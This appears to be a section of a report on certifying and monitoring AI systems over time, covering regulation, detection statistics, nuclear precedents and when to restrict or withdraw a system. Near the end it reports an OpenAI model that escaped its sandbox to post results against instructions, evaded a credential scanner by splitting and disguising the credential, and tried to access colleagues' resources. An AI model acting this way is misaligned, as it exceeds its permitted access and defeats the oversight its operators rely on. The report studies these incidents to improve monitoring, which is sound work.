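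Even when a system is frozen, people will bring it new tasks and attackers will keep looking for weaknesses. Freezing also stops improvements. If a researcher finds a security hole the day after the evaluation, a strict freeze keeps it open until someone evaluates the repair. An agent without memory may also be useless for work that lasts weeks. Freezing suits a system with a narrow job and stable surroundings, such as one that sorts incoming invoices. The freeze needs an exception for urgent repairs, with a quick test before release and a full one afterwards.

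### Restricting its use

The operator can also make each failure less harmful. If the shop lowers the agent's maximum refund from 50 dollars to 5, its owner can tolerate ten times as many mistakes for the same loss. The failure limit then rises to 1 in 100 and the interval to 2.5τ, exactly as if the developer had run ten times as many tests, which would cost much more than changing a setting.

A hard cap can make it unnecessary to estimate a growth rate. If separate software stops the agent from paying more than 1,000 dollars a month without a person's approval, the agent alone cannot make more than 1,000 dollars of wrong payments a month, however quickly its failure rate doubles. But if each refund is 50 dollars, a person has to check all but twenty of the month's payments. Most restrictions make the agent less useful in some way like this, so the operator will be under pressure to relax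 them.

Restrictions can also fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and has since designed its controls so that one compromised component does not by itself give access to the internet. A certifier who relies on a barrier should therefore test the barrier as well as the agent, and check what protection remains if the barrier fails. A barrier may still be the best option for harms where even one case is too many.

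### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device that contains AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

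Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in lung scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new scanners, but to release the new version only if it finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a reserved test set and raises no more false alarms than the original.

Approving the pass mark for future changes in advance avoids the main fault of a freeze, because the maker can improve the product quickly. It also means the regulator has approved the pass mark before anyone has a new version to defend. This approach works best when the maker can foresee the changes and test everything they are likely to affect, which is hard with general-purpose models. Training a model on insecure code has changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects, so testing only the new skill would not be enough. The maker might have to repeat most of the original evaluation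 for every change, in which case advance approval would save time on approval but little on testing.

The plan also has to compare each version with the first authorised one, so that small permitted losses do not add up. Even then, it covers only the maker's own changes unless it includes rules for other changes, such as a memory that fills up by itself or a shift in what users ask.

### Short and staged approvals

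The remaining choice is to approve the system for a short time or a narrow use, then extend the approval as evidence accumulates. Dynamic certification is a form of this in which the certificate lists which uses are permitted in which settings. Developers begin with models and laboratory tests. They then try the system in real surroundings under close control, seeking out difficult situations. Finally, they release it for the listed uses and monitor it closely. They can return to an earlier stage at any point, and can change the design as well as the list.

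A delivery drone that must land wherever it is when it loses its wireless connection could land on a delivery robot. Before building anything, engineers can model the streets as a grid and calculate the chance of this for different rates of connection loss. A certifier could first approve only districts where the risk stays low even with poor reception. If trials then show that reception is reliable in other districts, the certifier could add them.

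Approving a system in stages limits the harm from a wrong estimate and gathers evidence under real conditions that no laboratory can fully reproduce. US authorities approve drugs in a broadly similar way, requiring trials of increasing size before general use. But the early stages expose real people to a system that the certifier does not yet understand. Frequent renewals are also expensive, and an office that has renewed a certificate twenty times may stop looking closely. Each approval must still expire before a flaw growing at the fastest plausible rate would reach the limit.

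Clean renewals also provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose the refund agent passes 10,000 fresh tests every 26 days, and its failure rate might be doubling every month. Earlier rounds are then weaker evidence about today's agent, because the failure rate was lower at the time. However many rounds the agent passes at that spacing, the whole record is equivalent to only about 22,000 clean tests on the current agent. That would support an interval of about six weeks, but never a year. To justify a longer approval, the developer has to measure how fast the failure rate grows, for instance by testing copies whose memories are older than any in the shop.

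## Monitoring the system after release

Scheduling the next evaluation protects people only if the flaw grows no faster than the certifier assumed. Monitoring checks that assumption while the system is in use. It can also shorten the time a flaw has to grow, because an operator who notices a problem can act before the interval T ends. European law requires monitoring for many AI systems but has few rules on how quickly it has to work.

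### The duty for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a lift. The current text of *Article 72*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers of these systems to actively collect and analyse data on their performance "throughout their lifetime", so that the providers can judge whether the systems still comply with the Act. Providers must also write a monitoring plan and, where relevant, examine how their systems interact with other AI systems. The article sets no monitoring interval. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan.

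Nobody has to do this yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts. The regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72, but the Council of the European Union explained before the regulation's adoption that duties of this kind have no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems.

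Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption is a problem because flaws can grow in use without any change to the design. A company could start selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and never redesign it. The agent's memory could fill with bad examples for years, and the company would have no duty under Article 72 to look for the effects.

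### What the EU Code asks of developers

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more specific, and it already applies to the companies that signed it. Measure 3.5 of its safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to gather information on a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. They use this information to judge whether the risk could have become unacceptable and whether the report to the EU's AI Office needs an update. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for finding faults, and searches of public forums and known malware. A developer that builds its own products on the model must also monitor it inside those products, which matters because they contain the memory and tools.

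Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules give critics valuable protection, but the access covers versions of the model and their written reasoning, so an evaluator would normally start with a fresh copy that lacks anything added by months of use.

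Under Measure 1.2, the developer must assess the model more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment if the lighter evaluations, the monitoring or an incident gives cause for concern. Under Measure 7.6, a near miss can be enough to require an updated report, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
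|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Each deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that takes three months to notice can still report on time.

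### Calendar intervals and growth rates

The Code's regular deadlines follow the calendar. Developers must report on their most capable models every six months and review their safety frameworks every twelve. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. None of these intervals is based on an estimate of how fast a flaw grows.

Medical device law draws on more practical experience and combines scheduled reports with reports triggered by trends. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires safety reports every year for the riskier classes of device and every two years for a middle class. These intervals sensibly depend on how much harm a device could do, but they don't account for how fast the danger grows. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could change the balance between the device's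 benefits and risks. They must state beforehand how often they expect such incidents and how they will recognise an increase.

| Duty | What sets the timing | Link to growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | No interval | None |
| EU Code, lighter evaluations | Triggers the developer chooses | Possible, if the developer has measured growth |
| EU Code, model report | Material changes and incidents, or six months | Indirect |
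| Illinois audits | One year | None |
| EU medical devices, periodic report | One or two years | None |
| EU medical devices, trend report | A significant rise in incidents | Direct |

The trend rule is the only one in the table under which measured growth is itself the reason to act. An AI developer could write the same rule into its framework under the Code, using the triggers in Measure 1.2. The developer would need something to count, a baseline rate, and a statistical test to decide when the count has risen.

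### Precursors and the nuclear industry

Serious failures are usually too rare to provide a useful count, so the operator needs to track their precursors, which are more common, and to know how often each type leads to a failure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked this way since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take an event that did no serious damage, such as a backup generator that failed to start, and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong. If a fault lasted for weeks, they calculate how much it added to that probability during those weeks. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

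The accident at Three Mile Island shows what such analysis is for. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, somebody found the problem after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators made the same mistake. This time the reactor had been running at nearly full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

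An AI operator can apply the same method wherever a barrier can stop an agent's mistake from causing harm. Suppose checking software blocks 99 out of 100 refunds that the shop's agent attempts without a matching purchase. If the agent makes 300 such attempts in a month, the operator should expect three to get through as wrong payments. A rise from three wrong payments to four could easily be chance, but a rise from 300 attempts to 400 almost certainly is not, because chance alone would usually move that count by only about 17 either way.

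The nuclear method depends on a model of the plant that shows which combinations of faults damage the core. Nobody has such a model for most harms from general-purpose AI. An AI system that gives a user slightly too much chemical detail may have come closer to contributing to an attack, but no one can say whether the probability of an attack is one in a thousand or one in a billion. For these harms, an operator can still count worrying events but cannot convert the count into an estimate of risk.

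The link between blocked attempts and wrong payments can change, even if it was measured well. If the refund agent learned to split a large refund into small ones that passed the check, blocked attempts would fall while wrong payments rose. The operator therefore has to keep reviewing a random sample of the payments that the software let through.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety case provides a more systematic way to choose what to count. Its main claim might be that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians, and a lesser claim supporting it might be that the car keeps one metre away from them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the car can check this lesser claim as it drives. Each violation suggests that something is not working as intended, even when nobody gets hurt. Engineers call such a measure a safety performance indicator, and crossing its threshold casts doubt on a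 particular claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for these indicators.

The same indicator can apply to one car or to the whole fleet. A single car that keeps coming too close to pedestrians may have dirty sensors, but if the whole fleet does so, the design or the safety case is probably wrong.

For agents with their own memories, the count for each copy matters at least as much as the total. Suppose 1,000 shops each run a copy that handles the same number of tasks, and ten of the copies have drifted until they fail 50 times as often as the rest. Those ten shops have a serious problem, but the average failure rate rises by only 49 per cent, which could take weeks to show on a fleet-wide chart.

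An indicator also has to measure whether the system's work is correct. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a lender whose credit-scoring model meets a new type of customer. The model scores every application on time and in the expected format, but its decisions get steadily worse. Software that checks only whether the service is running reports no fault. Shelby recommends monitoring the inputs and the accuracy of the scores, and deciding in advance how inaccurate they can become before the service counts as having failed. The example is invented, but the remedy is sound because it gives the monitor a value for the failure limit L.

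Acting on small failures also makes a system safer over time. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop of a fleet that keeps operating after a fault is discovered. Under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect. The result supports keeping aircraft in service while engineers fix the faults, provided the first failures are not catastrophic.

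### How long detection takes

Suppose a system handles a million tasks a day and fails on 1 in every 100,000, or ten a day. Reviewers check a random 1 per cent of tasks, so on average they see one failure every ten days, and they recognise half of the failures they see. The expected time until the first detection is therefore 20 days, by which time the system has failed about 200 times.

If f is the share of tasks reviewed and s the share of failures that reviewers recognise, the expected number of failures up to the first detection is

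1 / (f × s) = 1 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 200

Neither the failure rate nor the number of tasks appears in this formula. A flaw that is ten times rarer takes ten times longer to find but still causes about 200 failures first. If each failure costs 50 dollars, the operator can expect to lose 10,000 dollars before learning of the problem. If each failure could kill someone, random review of 1 per cent of tasks is inadequate.

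| Share of tasks reviewed | Reviews a day | Expected time to first detection | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 days | 200 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 4 days | 40 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 2 days | 20 |
| 100% | 1 million | 5 hours | 2 |

These figures are averages. With 1 per cent reviewed, there is a 5 per cent chance that the first detection takes more than 60 days, by which time about 600 failures have occurred. Training the reviewers to recognise every failure would at best halve the figures in the last two columns.

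Choosing well which tasks to review can help far more. Suppose half of all failures occur in a risky 1 per cent of tasks, such as refunds to new customers. Reviewing all of those tasks takes the same 10,000 reviews a day, but reviewers see half of all failures and recognise a quarter of all failures. They make their first detection after about four failures, or ten hours. The operator still needs some random reviews, because the next flaw may appear in tasks that nobody thought risky.

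When the failure rate grows, the first detection tends to come sooner but is less reassuring. Suppose the rate starts at ten failures a day and doubles every week, and reviewers again check a random 1 per cent of tasks. The expected number of detections reaches one after 11 days instead of 20. By then the system has failed about 200 times, the same number as in the constant case, but it is now failing 30 times a day. If the operator takes another week to respond, it will fail about 300 more times, compared with 70 at a constant rate. The operator also cannot tell from one detected failure that the rate is rising.

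### Telling a real rise from chance

An operator who has accepted some failures needs to know when failures become more frequent. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small daily excesses, so it can reveal a run of slightly bad days that an alarm based on each day's failures alone would miss. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories.

Let the operator review a random 10 per cent of tasks. At the accepted rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers then recognise a failure every two days on average. Suppose the failure limit is four times the accepted rate, at which they would recognise two a day. The operator keeps a score that starts at zero and changes each day:

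Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1)

Here xₜ is the number of failures recognised on day t. The operator subtracts 1 each day, which is between the 0.5 failures expected per day at the accepted rate and the 2 expected at the limit. The score therefore keeps returning to zero while the failure rate is normal, and climbs when the rate approaches the limit. If reviewers recognise 2, 0, 2, 3 and 1 failures on five successive days, the score goes 1, 0, 1, 3, 3. The operator raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

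This table gives the average waiting times if failures occur independently and the score starts at zero:

| Alarm score | Time between false alarms at the accepted rate | Delay if the rate doubles | Delay if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 174 days | 15 days | 3.5 days |
| 4 | 632 days | 24 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 2,250 days | 34 days | 5.5 days |

Raising the alarm score by one makes false alarms about three and a half times rarer. Detecting a large rise in the failure rate then takes only a day longer, but detecting a small one takes nine or ten days longer. With an alarm score of 4, a doubling of the rate does more harm than a quadrupling because it takes longer to detect. The system fails about 470 times before the operator learns that the rate has doubled, compared with about 180 times when it has quadrupled.

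The simple rule, which raises an alarm on any day with four or more recognised failures, performs worse than a CUSUM with an alarm score of 4. It gives a false alarm every 571 days, slightly more often than the CUSUM, and takes an average of 53 days to detect a doubled failure rate and seven days to detect a quadrupled one.

CUSUM can't make up for too few reviews. With 1 per cent of tasks reviewed instead of 10, the operator would have to count failures over ten-day periods, and every duration in the table would be ten times as long. Detecting a quadrupled rate would then take about 45 days, during which the system would fail 1,800 times.

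*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) warns that monitoring many measures produces more false alarms and more missed problems, and can overwhelm engineers. If an operator runs 50 independent charts with an alarm score of 4, there will be a false alarm about every 13 days. Raising the alarm score to 7 would cut this to about one every 18 months across all 50 charts, but the average delay in detecting a doubled rate would grow from 24 days to about two months. An operator is probably better off with a few indicators closely linked to serious harm than with a large dashboard.

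Real failures also tend to come in clusters. One broken database can cause ten failures in an afternoon, and then the system may work normally for a month. Pan and colleagues recommend sequential tests for AI systems whose models, documents and tools keep changing, but warn that field records often vary more than they would under the simplest statistical assumptions. If the system has enough records of its own, the operator should therefore use them to set the alarm score.

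### Comparing the delay with the growth

A certifier can now compare the speed of the monitoring with the growth of the flaw. Let a be the failure rate at which the monitor reliably raises an alarm, D the average delay at that rate, and R the time the operator then takes to act. If the rate doubles every τ days, the operator acts before it reaches the limit L on average only if

D + R < τ × log₂(L / a)

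In the CUSUM example, let a be twice the accepted rate. The limit is four times the accepted rate, so L/a is 2 and its logarithm is 1. With an alarm score of 4, D is about 24 days. If the operator needs a week to act, the total is 31 days. This monitor is fast enough for a flaw that doubles every two months and only just fast enough for one that doubles every month. If the flaw doubles every week, the rate will probably pass the limit before anyone acts. (The calculation is slightly pessimistic, since a rate that keeps rising sets off the alarm sooner. On the other hand, D is an average and some alarms will come much later.)

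The operator can also use the formula to decide whether to spend money on detection or on response. If software suspended the agent as soon as an alarm sounded, the operator would save seven days. Doubling the number of reviews would save about twelve days, because failures would accumulate on the chart twice as fast.

Some flaws grow too fast for a chart of daily counts to catch. A long conversation, for example, can become unsafe within minutes. For these flaws, the operator needs a separate guard that checks each action, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The operator can then count the guard's interventions and chart them over a longer period.

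### When the monitor no longer fits the system

These calculations all treat s, the share of failures that reviewers recognise, as constant, but it may fall for an agent that learns. Developers usually tune automatic monitors using the version they are about to release, choosing which inputs to block and which patterns in the model's written reasoning to flag. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such a monitor may later raise alarms about tasks the system has learned to handle well and miss new kinds of failure as the system's reasoning changes.

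The second error can hide growth completely. Suppose the failure rate rises fivefold while s falls from 50 to 10 per cent. The number of recognised failures stays the same, so the CUSUM score stays near zero although the system has passed its limit. The operator can keep measuring s with known failures, as in tests before release, but a monitor that finds all of these may still miss a new kind. People who read a random sample without the monitor's help are more likely to notice something unfamiliar.

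Adversaries can also learn what the operator monitors. Shen and colleagues note that people can game a fixed set of measures. An attacker who knows that the operator reviews large refunds will ask for small ones.

### Use that the developer cannot see

A developer gets the most information about its model when people use the developer's own products. If another company builds an agent on the model, that company usually holds the agent's memory and logs, and the developer may learn of a problem only from a complaint. If anyone can download the weights, the developer may receive no records. It can search public forums and known malware, as the Code suggests, but it will find only the uses that somebody has made public. It also cannot count the tasks people run on their own computers, so it cannot calculate a failure rate from the incidents it finds.

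Privacy limits what an operator can see in its own service. Conversations may contain medical details or trade secrets, and customers have good reason to want them deleted. The Code therefore suggests logging methods that protect privacy, such as analysing data about a conversation instead of its content. Article 72 excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces. These protections are reasonable, but they make failures harder to find. An operator who deletes logs after 30 days and notices a problem on day 60 cannot establish when it began or how fast it grew.

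Shen and colleagues also note that nobody knows which records a future investigator will need. An operator could keep detailed records for a small random sample of tasks and delete the rest early. But if a flaw affects 1 task in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 tasks will probably contain no example of it.

### What a lack of incident reports means

The number of incident reports depends on how much people use a system, how often it fails, and what share of the failures people report. A rise from 10 reports last year to 20 this year may mean that the system has become more dangerous, but if use tripled, the number of reports per use fell by a third. If the developer also added a "report a problem" button, the two years can hardly be compared.

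Pan and colleagues therefore use published accounts of AI incidents to classify causes but not to calculate failure rates. They recommend that incident registers also publish how much each system was used, for example in hours of work or calls to software tools.

The rule of three applies to a record with no reports only if people report every failure. If they report only 1 failure in 100, a million tasks without a report give an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million. If the operator does not know what share of failures people report, it cannot calculate a limit from the absence of reports.

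The Code's deadlines for serious incidents do not solve this problem, because the developer must first learn that its model was involved. The Code recognises that information about the events leading up to an incident may be scattered or overwritten by then, so developers have to record it beforehand. The incident report must also include any related patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses, but a developer that collected no such data would have none to report.

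### Evidence on how well monitoring works

There is little public evidence about monitoring in real service. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test using an AI system that checks company accounts for unrecorded debts and for events after the end of the financial year. The researchers made 120 bundles of documents, planted errors of five types in some of them, and ran the system 220 times. The system was at an early stage, and they knew its components did not yet work together properly.

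The monitors produced more than 10,000 findings but could not distinguish the bundles with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the components were connected hid the errors' effects. The monitors found those faults, and one monitor identified a missing connection in every run. Automatic rules then sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 less serious ones to routine tracking, so people had to examine only one in 43.

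The test shows that an operator can receive thousands of accurate warnings and still be unable to see the errors that matter to a customer. Sorting the findings cut the number of reviews by a factor of 43, but this helps only if the remaining reviews include the serious problems. The documents were synthetic, the system was known to be faulty, and most of the researchers work for Reins AI, a company with an interest in such methods. Monitoring might do much better on a mature system, and Boston and colleagues expect it to become useful for finding individual errors once developers have repaired the connections.

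Two incidents at OpenAI provide some evidence from practice. The company noticed the flattery in its GPT-4o update within about three days, and very many people could see it in ordinary conversations. But the notes its agents left for one another before the Hugging Face attack accumulated for more than seven weeks, until an outage led OpenAI to take the note store offline. The notes were in OpenAI's own systems, so access was not the main obstacle. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with the arithmetic, in which detection depends on how many failures somebody looks at and recognises.

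Developers could produce better evidence at modest cost by repeating the planted-error test on systems in use. They would send known failures through a live system every month, with safeguards to prevent harm, and publish the share that monitoring caught. If the share fell from 50 to 20 per cent over six months, an operator who reviewed 1 per cent of tasks would know to expect 500 failures before detecting one, up from 200.

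## Deciding whether to continue, restrict or withdraw

When monitoring finds a flaw or signs of growth, at least one of the values behind the certificate was probably wrong. The certifier has to find out which one, work out how soon the flaw will reach the failure limit, and decide whether people can keep using the system in the meantime.

### Whether the flaw grew or the tests missed it

A flaw discovered after release may have grown in service, in which case the certifier assumed too low a growth rate g. Or it may have been present during testing, in which case the tests were worse than the certifier believed and the assumed d was too low. A flaw that the tests missed also casts doubt on their other results, including those for other systems.

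AI developers who keep an exact copy of the system they released can run the same new tests on that copy and on a copy from service. Engineers cannot make this comparison for a steel part, because they can no longer inspect it as it was on its first day.

Suppose the shop's refund agent seems to be failing more often two months after release. The developer runs 100,000 new tests on a copy with two months of memory. It makes 60 wrong payments, or 6 in 10,000, which is below the limit of 10 in 10,000. The developer then runs the same tests on the saved copy, whose memory is empty.

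If the saved copy makes 15 wrong payments, the failure rate has quadrupled in two months. At that pace it doubles every month and will reach the limit in log₂(10/6) = 0.74 months, or about 22 days.

If the saved copy also makes about 60 wrong payments, there is no sign that the flaw has grown, but the original evaluation is doubtful. An agent that fails 6 times in 10,000 on average has only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 realistic tests. The original tests were probably unlike real work, or the graders overlooked wrong payments.

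Running 10,000 tests on each copy may be too few to show whether the older copy is less reliable than the saved one. The developer might see six failures from the older copy and two from the saved one. If the two were equally reliable, chance alone would give the older copy six or more of the eight failures about one time in seven.

### What justifies each response

| Response | Evidence that justifies it |
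|---|---|
| Continue with closer checks | The cause is known, a single failure does limited harm, and there is time for at least two more checks before the limit |
| Restrict use | The flaw would reach the limit before a repair is ready, but the operator can enforce a restriction that keeps the harm acceptable |
| Repair and re-evaluate | The developer has found the cause, and the repaired system passes tests that played no part in the repair |
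| Withdraw | The system is past its limit and no restriction brings it back, or nobody can explain a flaw that could do very serious harm |

Suppose the refund agent's failure rate is doubling every month and will reach its limit in 22 days, but a repair will take 30. The shop cannot keep running the agent unchanged until the repair is ready. Clearing the memory would bring the rate back to 1.5 in 10,000 and give the developer 2.7 months. Lowering the maximum refund from 50 dollars to 5 would raise the limit tenfold and give about four months. The shop could do either today, and the developer would then have enough time for the repair.

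### Thousands of flakes in two Belgian reactors

In June 2012 inspectors examined the pressure vessel of Doel 3, a Belgian nuclear reactor connected to the grid in 1982. They were looking for cracks just beneath the vessel's lining, because a French plant had some. They found none, but their ultrasonic equipment detected several thousand flaws in the steel itself. In September inspectors found fewer flaws of the same kind at Tihange 2, whose vessel has the same design. The operator, Electrabel, had to keep both reactors shut until it satisfied the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC) that they were safe.

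According to FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015), the flaws were most likely hydrogen flakes, which are flat internal cracks, dating from the vessels' manufacture. Their number, shape, direction and position all fitted this explanation, and after 30 years of operation they still looked like typical flakes. FANC (2013) adds that their positions did not match the pattern of neutron radiation in the vessel, which counts against radiation as the cause. The manufacturer's magnetic inspections had found nothing, but that method could not detect cracks running parallel to the surface. Proving the flakes' origin would have required cutting up the vessels.

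Before allowing a restart, FANC required further checks of the ultrasonic method, strength tests on large samples of flaked steel, and a pressure test of both vessels. It decided beforehand that the vessels would pass the pressure test only if no crack started or spread. On 4 February 2013, Electrabel submitted its plan for the work, with acceptance criteria where they applied, and FANC approved it three days later. The vessels passed, and the reactors restarted in June.

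FANC had let Electrabel postpone some work until the next refuelling outage, and two of the postponed tests revealed problems. In February 2014, technicians cut open real flakes to check their ultrasonic measurements and found that the 2012 method had underestimated the size of many of them. In March, samples of flaked steel became much more brittle under radiation than Electrabel had predicted. Electrabel shut both reactors early, after they had run for about nine months based on an inspection method and a prediction that it had not fully checked.

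In the inequality, the first result raised the size of the known flaws, and the second could have lowered the failure limit L. Neither showed that the flaws had grown. But when inspectors examined the vessels again in 2014 with an improved method, they reported about 60 per cent more flaws than in 2012, and larger ones. To find out whether the flakes had grown, Electrabel reprocessed the raw data from both years with the same settings. The difference disappeared, so it had come from the more sensitive method. Bel V, FANC's technical subsidiary, cautioned that the reactors had run for less than a year between the inspections, too short a time to prove that the flakes were not growing.

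FANC therefore also needed to know what could make the flakes grow. Electrabel's experts thought only fatigue could, and calculated that its effect would be very small. The flakes lie nearly parallel to the vessel wall, and according to a passage quoted in FANC (2015), the stresses that would pull them open in operation are low. Two professors, Bogaerts of KU Leuven and Macdonald of Berkeley, publicly disagreed, arguing that hydrogen from the cooling water could collect inside the flakes and force them wider. FANC had a group of Belgian academics hear both sides and consult three outside specialists, two of whom Bogaerts had recommended. The group asked Electrabel for two more sets of calculations, and FANC then ruled out the hydrogen mechanism.

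FANC allowed both reactors to restart in November 2015 and to run until they were 40 years old. In a deliberately pessimistic calculation, more than 99.75 per cent of the flaw configurations were harmless, and more detailed analysis showed that the rest were acceptable under ASME's existing rules. Oak Ridge National Laboratory checked the work independently for FANC in *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2*, and the laboratory's own calculations agreed. This review did not cover the ultrasonic method, and the laboratory had previously done some work for Electrabel.

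Because some doubt about growth remained, FANC required another full inspection at the end of each reactor's next operating cycle and then at least every three years. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the first of these inspections again found additional flaws. Analysts again traced them to changed inspection conditions or to signals in older data and concluded that no new flakes had appeared.

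### What the critics said

Rebecca Harms, a Green member of the European Parliament, commissioned Ilse Tweer to review the decision. The summary in Greens/EFA's *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS* focuses on the steel that had become unexpectedly brittle, which came from a rejected French steam generator. Electrabel had treated this steel as representative of the reactor vessels, and FANC had accepted that. Tweer argues that it could not represent them because it had been manufactured and heat-treated differently.

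This criticism points to an awkward change of position. After the samples became more brittle than predicted, FANC concluded that the French steel was an outlier and that the vessels would probably not become as brittle. If the samples had behaved as predicted, Electrabel would presumably have presented them as good evidence about the vessels.

FANC had new evidence for changing its mind. Flaked steel from a German research programme had behaved as predicted, so flakes alone did not explain the extra brittleness of the French steel. As a precaution, FANC required the formulas it accepted for the vessels to include that extra brittleness. But nobody identified its cause, and nobody could test flaked steel from the vessels themselves, because the samples kept for monitoring came from areas without flakes.

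INRAG (2018), another critic, points to Bel V's own statement that the vessels' condition as measured in 2014 had "substantially increased structural significance" compared with 2012. The statement is compatible with a restart, since a more serious condition can still be within the limit, but it means that the margin FANC accepted in 2013 was smaller than it had seemed.

The evidence that the flakes were old seems strong, and the evidence that they were not growing is reasonable. The weakest part of the case is the prediction of how brittle the vessels' own flaked steel would become.

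### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI faced a similar decision about a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the model behaved when a limited number of staff used it internally.

In one case, staff told the model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and then submitted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model avoided detection by splitting the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoining them while its program was running.

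OpenAI's release tests had not covered such behaviour, and the company paused internal use. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole task, because each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

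OpenAI states no criterion, set in advance, for resuming use. The closest it comes is its judgement that every missed action was minor, which it made after seeing them. One of these actions was a failed attempt, without good reason, to log in to other employees' computing resources. This was the same kind of boundary-crossing that led to the pause, although calling it minor may be fair because it had no consequences.

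The replay was also a weak test of the repair. OpenAI acknowledges that the model would not necessarily try the same bad action again, so a replay without incident might mean only that the safeguards had nothing to catch. Four weeks without a serious incident are weak evidence too, because by the rule of three they are still consistent with an average of three serious incidents every four weeks, even if the monitor misses nothing.

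Restoring limited access was still defensible because OpenAI kept the number of users small and the monitor could interrupt the model. The evidence would not have supported a wide release.

### The EU Code and who decides

Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows a developer to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the developer can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Restricting a model can mean changing its licence or its rules of use. Withdrawing a product normally stops further supply, while recalling it also retrieves or disables what customers already have.

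The measure does not define "soon". One workable definition would be that the flaw could reach its limit before the developer can finish and test a repair. By that definition, the refund agent would need a restriction now, although its failure rate is still 40 per cent below the limit.

Under the Code, the developer makes these decisions itself. One way to meet the Code's rules on responsibility is to assign risk oversight to a board committee and risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. The Code also suggests giving risk staff enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking.

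The people closest to a system should be able to stop it without asking anyone, because a needless delay in pausing can cause harm, while a needless pause usually just costs money. Restarting the system should require approval from someone who does not profit from the restart. In Belgium, Electrabel could shut its reactors whenever it chose but needed permission from the nuclear regulator, FANC, to start them again. OpenAI, by contrast, both paused its own model and approved its return.

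### When a repair needs a new assessment

A repair can introduce new flaws, as welders found when their repairs cracked, and it also invalidates some of the old evidence. Suppose the developer retrains the refund agent and expects this to reduce the rate of wrong payments from 6 in 10,000 to 0.6 in 10,000. The earlier tests cannot confirm this because they were run on the agent before it was retrained. To support the new figure, the developer needs 50,000 tests of the retrained agent with no wrong payments.

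How much of the existing evidence remains valid depends on what the repair changes. Capping payments in separate software leaves the model's test results valid, but retraining can affect behaviour unrelated to the original fault. Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, preserves the most evidence because that version already has a record in service.

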